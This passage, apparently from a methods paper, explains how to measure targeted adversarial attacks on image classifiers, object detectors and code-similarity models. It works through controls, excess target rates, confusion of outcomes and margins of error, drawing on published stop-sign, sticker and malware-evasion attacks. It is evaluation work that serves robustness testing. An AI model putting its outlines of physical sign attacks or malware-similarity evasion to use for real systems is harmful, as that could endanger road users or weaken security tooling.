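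Optimised perturbations can also produce some wrong classes more often than others when nobody has chosen a target. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed a single faint, untargeted pattern that makes a classifier change its label for most pictures. For GoogLeNet, they drew a graph with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its pictures received after the perturbation. The arrows converged on a few classes, which they call dominant labels, and they suspect that these classes take up large regions of the space of possible images. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) repeated this on a smaller set of pictures and again found dominant labels, although the errors also tended to stay within a category, such as cats being labelled as dogs. The most common wrong answer can therefore depend on the object in the picture,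 so a control has to use the same objects as the attack.

None of these experiments used blurry dots on a lens. Noise changes every pixel, whereas six dots leave much of the picture intact, so a sticker may cause weaker drift towards a single wrong class. But OpenCLIP's 20% is an average over pictures of all 1,000 classes, and the errors in a video of one object may well be more concentrated. ResNet-50 may still tend to predict "mouse" for a slightly degraded view of that keyboard.

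The row for street signs with 50 random targets is much better evidence than the argument about frequent hits, for the same reason as the random targets in Athalye and colleagues' simulations. If the dots only spoiled the pictures, the 50 target rates would all be shares of the same wrong answers, which made up 82% of predictions, so their mean could not exceed 1.6%. The mean was 33%, so the simulated dots must have done something specific to each target. This argument doesn't work for the videos, because no object has more than two targets, and "mouse" and "space bar", which are found beside or on a keyboard, hardly look like random draws.

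### The clean scene

The easiest comparison is to film the same object without the sticker, using the same camera and path. This excludes errors that the model makes even without the sticker, many of which a moving camera can cause. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 24 pixels. A ResNet-50, the same type of network as in the sticker study, classified 76% of the untouched pictures correctly and 63% after one random rotation and shift. When they tried 775 combinations on each picture and counted an error if the network misclassified any of them, accuracy fell to 31%. A tester who counts every frame of a video should expect something closer to the random result than to the worst-case figure, which would apply if the tester picked out the most damaging frame.

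*Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) turned and moved simulated objects in front of the classifier Inception-v3 and found that a rotation of only 8 degrees or a 5.4% change in size could cause an error. Later designs have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) tested models built to withstand shifts in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other. A realistic one-pixel shift, which brings new content in at the edge, could still fool them 11% of the time.

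These studies concern errors of any kind, so they cast more doubt on the sticker videos' misclassification rates than on their target rates. Some of the 158 to 253 "other" frames in each video were probably misclassified because of the viewpoint alone. The target rate also needs a clean row, even though it was 0% on clean ImageNet pictures, because a real mouse may lie at the edge of the filmed desk, and "space bar" correctly describes part of the keyboard in a close-up.

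A clean run should keep a blank transparent sheet over the lens, because the sheet can blur the picture or catch the light. Comparing this run with one that has nothing on the lens shows the effect of the sheet alone. If the tester can't repeat a hand-held path exactly, the camera can stop at fixed positions while someone swaps the sheets. Li and colleagues had already photographed one view with and without a dot to fit their simulation, so a clean row for the videos would have needed little extra equipment.

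A tester can't use a clean scene to distinguish the effect of a targeted sticker from that of a dirty lens, because both would cause errors that don't occur in the clean run.

### Random dots

A random-dot sticker has the same number of dots as the attack, with the same size, opacity and choice of colours, but in random positions. If it produces "mouse" much less often than the attack does, simply having six blurry spots on the image is not enough to explain the result.

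The control dots have to match the attack's colours because Li and colleagues chose their ten colours for the damage they do, by placing single dots at random and counting how often each colour made a ResNet misclassify a picture. A control in harmless colours would therefore make the attack look more specific than it is. Repeating the random-dot experiment and counting how often the model gives the target class would help to interpret their one-dot result. A single well-placed dot made the model classify 27.9% of keyboards as "mouse", but only the excess over the rate for randomly placed dots can be attributed to the search.

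The control needs several random stickers, because any single arrangement may happen to be unusually harmless or damaging. With 19 random stickers and one attack sticker, the attack would have a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first if its arrangement were no more effective than a random one. In a digital test, the tester can easily run hundreds of random arrangements.

Control perturbations of the same size can do very different amounts of damage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared several patterns of the same overall strength on the classifier CaffeNet. Their optimised pattern changed the label of 85% of the pictures, while random noise changed 10%. They also tried random mixtures of 100 patterns that summarise the directions in which single pictures most easily cross into another class, and one such mixture changed nearly 38%. An attack would therefore outperform plain noise far more easily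 than it would outperform the mixture, although both controls are random and the same size.

The most demanding control of this kind is an untargeted attack under the same limits, here six dots that the search places to cause any error. It does about as much damage as the targeted sticker, or more. If it also produces "mouse" as often, then "mouse" is a dominant label and targeting it did not increase its rate.

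A tester can quickly spot a likely dominant label by showing the model the control dots on a plain background before filming anything. *FG-UAP* (2022) computed untargeted universal patterns for several networks and found that the most common wrong answer was always the class the network gave to the pattern without a photograph underneath. If the model labels the dots as the intended target, the tester should expect a high target rate from the control too.

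### Flipped and shuffled perturbations

Random dots work as a control for a sticker, but most digital perturbations are too intricate to imitate with a random pattern. A tester can flip the perturbation instead, as Elsayed and colleagues did in their experiment on people. They also tested the flipped control on two models that weren't used to build the perturbations. The models chose the target class for 57% to 89% of the images with upright perturbations, and for at most 1.5% with flipped ones. The weakest result was for vegetables, where they perturbed broccoli towards cabbage and the reverse. One of the models classified 13% of the vegetable images correctly and 57% as the target when the perturbation was upright, compared with 85% and 0% when it was flipped.

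On the ten models used to build the perturbations, the target rates were 100% with the upright perturbation and 0% to 5% with the flipped one. The first rate is 100% because Elsayed and colleagues kept only the images that had fooled all ten models, so the two new models give the fairer comparison. The effect was much weaker in people, and in 61 of the 91 individual results, accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one.

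Flipping the perturbation breaks its match with the picture, which also makes it an imperfect control. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that a large perturbation may cover the part of the picture that distinguishes a cat from a dog, while the flipped version covers something unimportant. The upright version would then cause more errors without suggesting any particular class. When they gave people unlimited time to choose between cat and dog, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one, and they accept that hidden detail may explain some of the original effect. They also note that someone with only two buttons can't report seeing a third class. A classifier with 1,000 labels can predict a third class, and the "other" count records those predictions.

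For a pattern that is the same on every picture, such as a sticker, mirroring it left to right can make a poor control. ImageNet classifiers usually train on mirrored copies of pictures as well as the originals, so they treat a picture and its mirror image nearly alike. A keyboard seen through the mirrored sticker is the mirror image of a mirrored keyboard seen through the original sticker. Mirrored keyboards look much like ordinary ones, so the mirrored sticker may produce "mouse" almost as often as the original does, and the tester would wrongly attribute the original sticker's effect to generic damage. Turning the sticker upside down avoids most of this problem, because classifiers rarely train on upside-down pictures.

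To check whether a sticker with six coloured dots works only by hiding detail, the tester can swap the dots' colours and leave their positions unchanged. The shuffled dots cover the same parts of the picture, so they should work about as well if the attack works only by hiding something. Shuffling the individual pixels of a smooth pattern is a poor control because it produces grainy noise, which is a different kind of disturbance.

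### Excess target rate and target share of errors

Two figures summarise these comparisons. The excess target rate is the target rate under attack minus the target rate under a control perturbation:

excess = t(attack) − t(control).

The target share of errors, t / (t + o), needs no control run.

Suppose that under attack, a model assigns 200 of 1,000 pictures to the correct class, 600 to the target class and 200 to other wrong classes. The table compares this result with two possible results for a random-dot control.

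| Invented run | Correct | Target | Other | Target share of errors | Excess of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 200 | 600 | 200 | 75% | |
| Control A | 700 | 20 | 280 | 7% | 58 points |
| Control B | 250 | 500 | 250 | 67% | 10 points |

If the tester gets control A, random dots almost never produce the target, so the attack's 60% is good evidence that it can choose the output. With control B, random dots produce the target half the time, so they would account for 50 of the attack's 60 percentage points. An attacker who only wants the model to answer "mouse" may not mind, since random dots would work nearly as well. But only the remaining ten points support a claim to be able to choose the output.

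The attack's own target share of errors is 75% in both cases, so it can't replace the control. It can also be high when the attack has little effect. An attack that causes only two errors in 1,000 pictures, both on target, scores 100%. Comparing the attack's share with the control's is more useful, because it partly allows for a difference in damage. Control A caused 300 errors and the attack caused 800. At control A's target share, 800 errors would include about 53 hits, which still leaves the attack nearly 55 points ahead. The same calculation with control B leaves the attack about 7 points ahead.

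The calculation assumes that the share stays the same as the damage grows. The experiments with noise suggest that it may rise, because the networks predicted fewer classes as the images got worse. A control that causes about as many errors as the attack, such as an untargeted sticker, makes the assumption unnecessary.

Results on clean images are not enough to calculate either figure. The model labeled the simulated keyboard images "mouse" 36 percentage points more often than the clean ones, but their excess target rate is unknown because Li and colleagues report no control perturbation.

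### Perturbations built for other targets

The best control for one targeted perturbation is often another perturbation made with the same method for a different target. If a tester builds one sticker for "mouse" and one for "envelope" this way, each can serve as the other's control, because they have similar dots, similar colours and a similar amount of optimisation, and differ only in their target.

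Veerabadran and colleagues used this design with 389 people. Each person saw two versions of the same picture, for example one perturbed towards "sheep" and one towards "chair", with no time limit. In some blocks of trials they were asked to pick the more sheep-like version, and in others the more chair-like one. Someone who preferred the less damaged picture would pick the same version in both blocks and score no better than chance. People slightly favoured the version perturbed towards the class they were asked about, with a bias of about 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no preference. The bias was reliable for all four pairs of classes.

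With more targets, the results form a cross-target table. In this invented example, a tester runs five stickers on the same 1,000 pictures of keyboards. Each row is a sticker, and each column counts the predictions of one class. The remaining predictions are correct or belong to classes outside the table.

| Sticker built for | "Mouse" | "Guitar pick" | "Envelope" | "Candle" | "Toaster" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
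| Mouse | **310** | 15 | 140 | 10 | 20 |
| Guitar pick | 40 | **260** | 150 | 15 | 10 |
| Envelope | 35 | 20 | **420** | 10 | 15 |
| Candle | 50 | 10 | 280 | **190** | 25 |
| Toaster | 45 | 25 | 160 | 20 | **330** |

The table is best read down the columns, which compare how often each sticker produces a given class. The candle sticker produces "candle" 190 times and no other sticker does so more than 20 times, so it does push the model towards its target. Its row alone could make it look like a failure, because it produces "envelope" even more often than "candle", but every sticker produces "envelope" at least 140 times. Comparing stickers within a column also changes their ranking. The envelope sticker has the highest target rate, 42%, but the other four stickers produce "envelope" 18% of the time on average, which leaves an excess of 24 points. The toaster sticker has a target rate of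 only 33% but a larger excess, 31 points.

In every column of this table, the sticker built for a class produces that class more often than any other sticker does. If the target used to build a sticker had no effect on what it produced, all 120 ways of pairing the five stickers with the five targets would be equally likely. At most one pairing matches every target with the sticker that produces it most often, so the chance of this result would be at most 1 in 120. With three targets the chance could be as high as 1 in 6, and five is the smallest number of targets that brings it below 1%.

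The published sticker videos contain a small part of such a table. Li and colleagues filmed a keyboard through a "mouse" sticker and through a "space bar" sticker. They don't report how often the "space bar" sticker produced "mouse", but those frames must be among its 158 "other" frames. The "mouse" sticker produced "mouse" in 548 frames, which is at least 390 more than the "space bar" sticker, or 39 points. The same reasoning gives at least 34 points for "space bar", 35 for "guitar pick" and 32 for "envelope", before allowing for uncertainty in the frame counts.

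If the two videos of each object show comparable views, a bias toward one class per object can't easily explain these lower bounds. The bounds make the evidence for targeting in the videos considerably stronger than it would be from frequent hits alone. The coffee mug has only one video, so no such bound exists for its 427 frames classified as "candle".

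## What the "other" predictions contain

The same "other" count can cover very different results. In Athalye and colleagues' test, 16 of the 100 photographs of the printed turtle fell under "other". If the classifier had called all 16 "assault rifle", which ImageNet lists separately from "rifle", 98 of the photographs would have been classified as some kind of rifle. If it had named 16 kinds of reptile, the perturbation would have changed those answers only slightly from "turtle". Sixteen unrelated labels would look like ordinary noise. If the classifier had answered "jigsaw puzzle" all 16 times, that would suggest a dominant label like those that untargeted universal perturbations produce. Some models can also return no answer. A tester therefore needs to list the classes under "other" with a count for each.

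### A stop sign that became a cake

*ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on an object detector, a model that finds the objects in a picture and returns a box, a class and a confidence score for each. The detector, Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. Several regions of different sizes can cover the same stop sign, so the attack has to change the predicted class in all of them. Chen and colleagues optimised over many random views, as Athalye and colleagues did for the turtle, but also averaged the loss for the target class over all the regions. They changed only the red area of the sign, not the white letters, so that people could still recognise it.

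The detector could recognize 80 classes of everyday objects. Chen and colleagues chose "person" and "sports ball" as targets because their size and shape are fairly similar to a stop sign's. They made one sign for each target and a third with no target, then printed the signs and photographed each one indoors from 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet) and angle (0 to 60 degrees). For each photograph they recorded the class of the highest-scoring box, or "undetected" if no box scored at least 30%. The table below tallies their results.

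| Printed sign | Stop sign (correct) | Target | Other class | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Sports ball | 1 | 6 | 8 (all "cake") | 0 |
| No target | 4 | n/a | 10 (9 "clock", 1 "cake") | 1 |

The person and sports-ball signs both have an untargeted success rate of 93%, because the detector missed or mislabelled each of them in 14 of 15 photographs. The target rate is 87% for the person sign and 40% for the sports-ball sign. The most common result for the sports-ball sign was "cake", which was not a target class.

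The cakes also follow a pattern, as they all came from photographs taken at 15 feet or less. The detector reported a cake in eight of those ten photographs, a sports ball in one and a stop sign in one. From 20 feet or more, it reported a sports ball, the target, in all five. The 40% therefore depends on how many photographs Chen and colleagues took from each distance, and using only those from 20 feet or more would have given 100%. As with the turtle, the errors outside the target were a by-product of the search, and Chen and colleagues don't explain why they were cakes.

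The three signs can serve as controls for one another. The detector never reported "sports ball" in the 30 photographs of the other two signs, so the sports-ball sign has an excess target rate of 40 points, even though the detector labeled that sign "cake" more often. It reported "cake" only once in those 30 photographs, so "cake" is probably not its usual answer for a damaged stop sign. The excess for "person", calculated the same way, is 87 points.

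The model classified the untargeted sign as a clock in nine of 15 photographs, including all seven taken between 10 and 20 feet away, each with a score of 99%. Naming "clock" as the target afterwards would have given a target rate of 60%, higher than the sports-ball sign's 40%.

Chen and colleagues also made weaker versions of the signs, which looked more like ordinary stop signs. The target rate fell to 13% for "person" and 27% for "sports ball". In the other 13 photographs of the weaker person sign, the detector correctly reported a stop sign. For the weaker sports-ball sign, it reported a stop sign seven times, a sports ball four times and nothing once, but it still reported a cake three times.

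The confidence threshold also affects the breakdown. Chen and colleagues lowered it from the software's default of 50% to 30% to make the test stricter for the attacker. The change does this for the untargeted sign, whose success rate would rise from 73% to 80% at the default setting, but it makes the test more lenient for the targeted signs. Four of the 13 "person" results scored between 41% and 49%, so at 50% those four photographs would count as undetected and the target rate would drop from 87% to 60%. The targeted signs' untargeted success rate would stay at 93%.

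### The same signs from a moving car

Chen and colleagues then put each strong sign in a car park and drove slowly towards it from about 200 feet away, filming through the windscreen. They ran the detector on every frame.

| Sign filmed | Frames | Stop sign (correct) | Target | Other class | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 405 | 1 | 190 | 0 | 214 |
| Sports ball | 445 | 0 | 160 | 0 | 284 |
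| No target | 367 | 0 | n/a | 6 ("bird") | 361 |

(In the remaining frame of the sports-ball video, the detector reported both an apple and a sports ball.)

They claim in their introduction that the detector consistently mistook the signs for the target objects in these tests. It did so in 47% of the frames for "person" and 36% for "sports ball". The counts much more strongly support the claim that the detector almost never recognised the altered signs. The detector also no longer predicted the cakes and clocks seen in the indoor test, and nearly all its errors other than the target class were missed detections. A breakdown of errors from an indoor test may therefore be a poor guide to which errors will occur on the road.

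The distinction could affect whether a car stops. If the software brakes for pedestrians, the car may still stop when the software mistakes a stop sign for a person, but it would drive past a sign that the software doesn't detect.

An ordinary stop sign, bought for the test, stood beside the altered one in every video, and the detector recognised the ordinary sign in every frame. The two signs shared the same light, motion and distance, so those conditions alone can't explain why the detector missed the altered sign. This is a better clean comparison than a second drive, which would never follow exactly the same path. However, the bought sign and the printed ones differed in material as well as pattern. An unaltered printed sign would have removed the difference in material. The videos also lack a control sign with a random pattern.

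Testers can also control the conditions by simulating them. *PADetBench* (2024) compares 23 physical attacks on 48 detectors in realistic simulated scenes, where weather, viewing angle and location can be the same for each attack.

### Sorting a detector's output

A detector needs four outcomes for each real object: correct, target, other class and undetected. With u for the undetected rate, the breakdown becomes

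c + t + o + u = 1,

where the denominator is the number of real objects under attack. If "untargeted success" includes undetected objects, as it does for Chen and colleagues, the tester has to state this.

To use these outcomes, a tester first has to match predicted boxes to objects. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box matches an object if its IoU with the object's true box and its confidence score both pass fixed thresholds. If no box matches, the object is undetected.

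More than one box often matches the same object. For example, a detector might put two boxes on a stop sign, one labeled "person" with a score of 0.7 and an IoU of 0.55, and one labeled "stop sign" with a score of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.9.

| Rule for several boxes | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the highest-scoring box | Target |
| Take the box with the greatest overlap | Correct |
| Accept any box with the correct class | Correct |

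All three rules are in use. Chen and colleagues took the highest-scoring box in their indoor test, and *compute_metrics* in Raster Vision, a library for analysing aerial images, keeps the box with the greatest overlap. When Chen and colleagues later compared several detectors, they counted an attack as failed if the detector reported any stop sign. For the original detector and the same 15 photographs, this rule raised the number of correct results from one to three for the person sign and from four to five for the untargeted sign. The number stayed at one for the sports-ball sign. So in two photographs of the person sign, the detector had given its highest score to a person but had also found the stop sign.

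Taking the highest-scoring box works well for the main table because it gives every object exactly one outcome. The tester can also report how many objects in the target column had a correct box as well. But if the system under test brakes whenever it detects a stop sign, accepting any correct box is closer to what the car would do.

False detections, boxes that match no real object, need a count separate from the four-way breakdown because a picture can contain any number of them. The tester can report the average number per picture, with and without the attack, and list those of the target class separately. Real objects of the target class also need labels, or a pedestrian walking behind the sign would count as a successful "person" attack.

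The sports-ball sign shows how the overlap threshold can turn a hit into a false detection. Chen and colleagues note that the pattern looks like a baseball or tennis ball painted on the upper right of the sign, and that the detector put its "sports ball" box there. If such a box covered a fifth of the sign, its IoU with the whole sign would be 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the sign would count as undetected and the ball as a false detection, although Chen and colleagues count this as reaching the target. A tester can reasonably accept a target box anywhere on the sign, but should set and state this rule before testing. The result also resembles labelling a keyboard "space bar", because the detector may be correctly recognising something that looks like a ball.

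### What papers and software libraries measure

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, found that papers define success rate differently for different kinds of attack. One attack on labels counts as successful if the detector gives the object the target label with an IoU above 0.3. For an attack that hides objects, the rule uses an IoU of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that depends on the detector. A third attack, which shifts the boxes, counts as successful when an object has no correct box left but still has a misplaced one with the right label.

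Many papers avoid the problem by reporting mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. mAP falls whether the attack hides objects, relabels them or adds false ones. Winter and colleagues add two measures that partly separate these effects. One is average precision calculated as if all classes were the same, so a wrong label doesn't lower the score. The other, the classification success ratio, is the share of real objects whose highest-scoring matching box has the correct class.

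On the detector YOLOv3, the EBAD attack, which tries to change labels, lowered the classification success ratio by 51.0% of its clean value and class-blind precision by only 19.5%. OSFD, an attack that aims for no particular outcome, lowered them by 70.2% and 93.5%. EBAD therefore mostly changed the labels of objects that the detector still found, while OSFD also greatly damaged the detector's ability to locate objects. These measures don't fully separate mislabelled objects from undetected ones, because Winter and colleagues divide the classification success ratio by all real objects, so both kinds of error lower it equally. Neither measure includes the target rate.

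Armory's *metrics package*, part of a software library for testing models under attack, comes closer to the four-way breakdown. It calculates three rates over the real objects, with thresholds of 0.5 for both overlap and confidence:

- The true positive rate is the share of objects with a matching box and the correct label.
- The misclassification rate is the share with a matching box and a wrong label.
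- The disappearance rate is the remainder.

It also counts false detections per picture, which it calls "hallucinations". Its misclassification rate combines the target class with other wrong classes and excludes undetected objects, so a tester has to split it to get the target rate. The definitions also don't specify how to count an object with one correct and one wrong box.

These measures can show what an attack does even without the target rate. Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* give results for simulated street scenes. In one of them, the Robust DPatch attack raised the disappearance rate from 19% to 27%, while the misclassification rate stayed at 6%. Hallucinations rose from 3.97 to 4.48 per picture, so most of the false detections under attack would probably have occurred without it.

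Another library, HEART, is less useful here. Its *Evaluation Metrics* page recommends measuring hallucination, disappearance and misclassification separately for detectors, but the metric classes the library documents cover accuracy, mAP, perturbation size, the quality of black-box attacks and differences in robustness between groups of data. HEART's *Glossary* calls accuracy under attack "robust accuracy" when it is measured over all samples and "adversarial accuracy" when it is measured over only the samples that the model classifies correctly without an attack. Many other papers use the two terms interchangeably.

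A confusion matrix, a table of true classes against predicted classes, may be the most convenient source for all four outcomes. For detectors, Ultralytics, which publishes the widely used YOLO models, adds a row and a column for objects without a box and boxes without an object. A tester can look up how many stop signs the model labeled "stop sign", "person" or each of the other classes, and how many it did not detect.

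### How close the wrong class is

On ImageNet, predictions under "other" often stay close to the true class. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues (2021) took 19,025 pictures that seven classifiers all labelled correctly. They used two common methods to push the pictures towards a target class on one classifier, then ran the altered pictures on the others. They studied the 289,244 cases in which one of these other classifiers gave neither the correct class nor the target.

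In 71.1% of these cases, the wrong answer was among the classifier's five highest-scoring classes for the clean picture. One of those five is the correct class, which leaves four wrong ones. If the errors were spread evenly across all 999 wrong classes, only 0.4% would fall in those four.

Ozbulak and colleagues also checked whether the errors stayed within related groups of classes. They used the hierarchy of WordNet, a database of English words from which ImageNet takes its classes. The last column below gives the share of errors that would stay in the group if they were spread evenly over all wrong classes.

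| Group of the true class | Classes in group | Errors within the group | With an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

Errors naturally stay within a larger group more often, as Ozbulak and colleagues point out, but the clustering relative to chance is strongest in the smallest group. Errors on canines stay within their group about 6.6 times as often as they would if spread evenly, and errors on felines about 43 times as often.

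Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown breeds of dog should count as a successful attack, given that a misread road sign can cause an accident. For an untargeted attack, the answer depends on what the system does with the label. In a targeted test, such an error isn't a hit, but listing the wrong classes helps to explain why the attack missed. An "other" column full of dog breeds suggests that the perturbation weakened the correct answer without pushing the model far towards "rifle". These figures come from classifiers that the attack was not built for, so the attacked model itself may make a different mix of errors. Misclassified man-made objects are also much less likely than misclassified organisms to get a label from their own group.

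Testers can measure closeness in several ways, which may give different results. With WordNet groups, the result depends on the level of the hierarchy, which the tester has to choose in advance. For example, a cat classified as a dog is in the wrong group at the level of felines but in the right one at the level of mammals. The ranking of classes on the clean picture depends on the model and the picture, and it can place unrelated things close together because they look alike or appear in the same scene. Filus and Cruz-Duarte's method uses a language model to compare class names. It gives a distance between any two classes, so it works for the target as well as the true class. But a measure based on meaning would probably not put cakes near either stop signs or sports balls, so it can't replace the list of names.

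Distances are most useful when the tester also measures them for the control. In an invented example, an attack and a control perturbation each produce 200 "other" predictions.

| "Other" predictions | Near the true class | Near the target | Near neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 120 | 50 | 30 |
| Control | 150 | 5 | 45 |

The attack produces neighbours of the target ten times as often as the control does, which is evidence that it pushes the model towards the target even when it misses. The 50 predictions still count as "other".

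### When the original and the target both match

The four outcomes for detectors assume that each object gets one label. Some models instead answer a separate yes-or-no question about each possible match, so they can accept both the original and the target. In *Attacking the First-Principle*, Sauger, Marion and colleagues (2026) studied models of this kind that compare functions (the small units that make up programs) compiled into machine code. Security software can use such models to recognise known malicious or vulnerable functions. The paper's attack, Kelpie, changes a function's code so that it resembles a chosen target function but still does its original job.

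For each altered function, Sauger and colleagues asked the model whether it was similar to the original and whether it was similar to the target. The two answers give four outcomes.

| | Target rejected | Target accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Original accepted** | Failure | Confusion |
| **Original rejected** | Evasion | Mimicry |

Only mimicry counts as a successful targeted attack. The table gives the percentages for eight models, tested on about 10,000 altered functions, and their mean.

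| Model | Mimicry | Evasion | Confusion | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeek | 74 | 9 | 12 | 5 |
| Asm2vec | 55 | 17 | 23 | 4 |
| GMN | 36 | 18 | 25 | 21 |
| jTrans | 36 | 16 | 43 | 5 |
| Trex | 36 | 11 | 50 | 4 |
| GGSNN | 32 | 39 | 23 | 7 |
| CLAP | 30 | 20 | 33 | 17 |
| HermesSim | 23 | 26 | 41 | 10 |
| Mean | 40 | 20 | 31 | 9 |

The mean mimicry rate is about 40%. The paper's main results differ from this table by two points for three of the models, which hardly changes the mean. The mimicry rate was zero for every model when the functions were unaltered, so the models' ordinary mistakes don't explain the result.

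GMN, jTrans and Trex all have a mimicry rate of 36%, but their other outcomes differ. GMN resisted the attack completely in 21% of cases, while Trex did so in only 4% and accepted both functions in half of all cases. Accuracy would hide this difference because confusion and evasion score the same, with one of the two questions answered correctly.

Whether confusion counts as a success depends on what the attacker needs. An attacker hiding a malicious function fails if the model still recognises the original, so Sauger and colleagues don't count confusion as a successful evasion. Confusion may be enough for an attacker who only needs a match with some approved function. The same question arises for the stop-sign photographs in which the detector found both a person and a stop sign.

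Sauger and colleagues also ran a search test, in which each model ranked a collection of functions by similarity to the altered one. A function counted as accepted if it was among the first K results. With K = 1, the mean rates over the eight models were 24% mimicry, 70% evasion and 6% failure. Confusion was impossible because only one function can come first. With K = 10, the mean rates were 43% mimicry, 30% evasion, 17% confusion and 10% failure.

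Evasion with K = 1 means that a third function ranked first, which is equivalent to "other class" for an image classifier. In the yes-or-no test, evasion shows only that the model rejected both functions as matches. To find out whether the model would match the altered function with a third one or with none, a tester would have to compare that function with the rest of the collection.

A larger K can make the attack look better or worse. For Trex, mimicry rose from 18% to 57% as K went from 1 to 10, because the target often appeared a little way down the list. For Asm2vec, it fell from 70% to 46% because, although the target was among the first ten results for 92% of the altered functions, the original function was there too in half of those cases.

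## Counting over image sets and video frames

Repeating a test on new images will give slightly different counts, so each rate needs a margin of error. The margin depends on the number of independent trials, which is easy to determine for unrelated photographs but harder for a video, where hundreds of frames may show nearly the same thing.

### Separate images

Suppose a tester draws 100 images at random from a large collection, and the model gives the target class for 45, the correct class for 32 and another class for 23, as in the earlier example. The textbook 95% margin for a rate p over n independent trials is

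1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n),

or about 10 points for the target rate. This formula works badly near 0% and 100%, and for a count of zero it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval avoids the problem. It contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error comes from the true rate and not the observed one.

| Outcome | Count | 95% interval, each alone | 95% interval, all three together |
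|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 45 | 36% to 55% | 34% to 57% |
| Correct | 32 | 24% to 42% | 22% to 44% |
| Other | 23 | 16% to 32% | 15% to 34% |

The intervals in the last column are wider to account for the chance that any of the three misses its true value. If each misses 5% of the time, at least one may miss up to 15% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.39 cuts each interval's miss rate to a third of 5%, which lowers that limit to about 5%.

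The three rates also depend on one another, because an image that goes to the target can't go to another class. This matters when a tester compares the target rate t with the other rate o from the same test. The margin for the difference is

1.96 · √((t + o − (t − o)²) / n),

which gives 22 ± 16 points here. Treating the two rates as if they came from separate tests would give ±13 points, which is too narrow.

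The true rate can be above zero even when the count is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of no hits in n trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. No hits in 100 images is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and no hits in 15 with up to 18%. Chen and colleagues' detector never reported a sports ball in 30 photographs of their other two signs, but its true rate for such photographs could be nearly 10%.

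When a tester runs an attack and a control on the same images, comparing the results image by image usually gives a more sensitive test. Say the attack reaches the target on 30 of 100 images and the control on 20. Treated as two unrelated samples, the rates differ by 10 ± 12 points, which is compatible with no difference. But suppose both reach the target on the same 19 images, the attack alone on 11 and the control alone on one. Only the 12 images where the results differ help show which perturbation is better. If neither were better, those 12 would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 1 would happen only 0.6% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which works equally well for comparing results with and without the perturbation. In the earlier table, 50 images went from correct to wrong under attack and two went the other way. A split at least that uneven would happen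 by chance less than once in a trillion tests.

As with the printed turtle, a narrow interval for one perturbation doesn't cover others made with the same method.

### Why neighbouring frames are not separate trials

In Li and colleagues' video of a keyboard filmed through the "mouse" sticker, the model gave the target class in 548 of 1,000 frames. The textbook formula, which assumes that every frame is an independent trial, gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points. But frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the keyboard from almost the same place, so the model will usually give the same answer. Copying each frame ten times would shrink the calculated margin to 1 point without adding information.

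To allow for this, score each frame 1 if the model gives the target and 0 otherwise. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of successive frames, and suppose that it decays geometrically, so that frames k apart have a correlation of ρᵏ. Adding up the correlations between all pairs of frames multiplies the variance of the target rate by about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The video is then worth only

n(eff) ≈ n · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

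independent frames, and n(eff) replaces n in the formula for the margin.

| Correlation between successive frames | Effective observations in 1,000 frames | 95% margin around 54.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 3 points |
| 0.5 | 333 | 5 points |
| 0.9 | 53 | 13 points |
| 0.95 | 26 | 19 points |

With a correlation of 0.9, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 68%, so the video wouldn't establish that the sticker works more than half the time.

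The value of 0.9 is only an illustration, because Li and colleagues published the totals but not the order of the frames. A tester who has the frames can estimate ρ by counting how often the score changes from one frame to the next. The expected share of successive pairs that differ is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). At a target rate of 54.8%, the score would change in about 495 of 1,000 pairs if the frames were independent, and in about 50 if their correlation were 0.9.

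With ρ = 0.9, keeping only every tenth frame saves work and loses almost no information, but the remaining frames are still correlated. Frames ten apart have a correlation of 0.35, so the 100 that remain are worth about 48 independent ones.

Geometric decay is an optimistic assumption when the camera is moving towards an object. If an attack works only from far away, the outcomes in the first half of the video will be similar, however many frames separate them.

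### More clips or more frames

A video also has conditions that stay the same throughout, such as the weather and the printed copy of the sticker, and adding frames cannot show what happens when they change. In *Query-Efficient Physical Hard-Label Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Feng, Fernandes and colleagues (2020) designed stickers for stop signs using only the labels that a classifier returned, and photographed each altered sign five times from each of 14 positions. For a sign with the target "turn left ahead", the target rate indoors was 55.7% (39 of 70 photographs) with the lights on and the same with them off. Outdoors it was 0 of 70. They attributed much of the drop to a blue patch that printed badly and looked different in sunlight, and digitally darkening the outdoor photographs raised the rate to 52.9%. The margin of error calculated from either indoor set would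 have been about 12 points, far too small to include the outdoor result.

For K clips of equal length, the variance of the overall target rate is roughly

σ²/K + p(1 − p) / (K · n(eff)),

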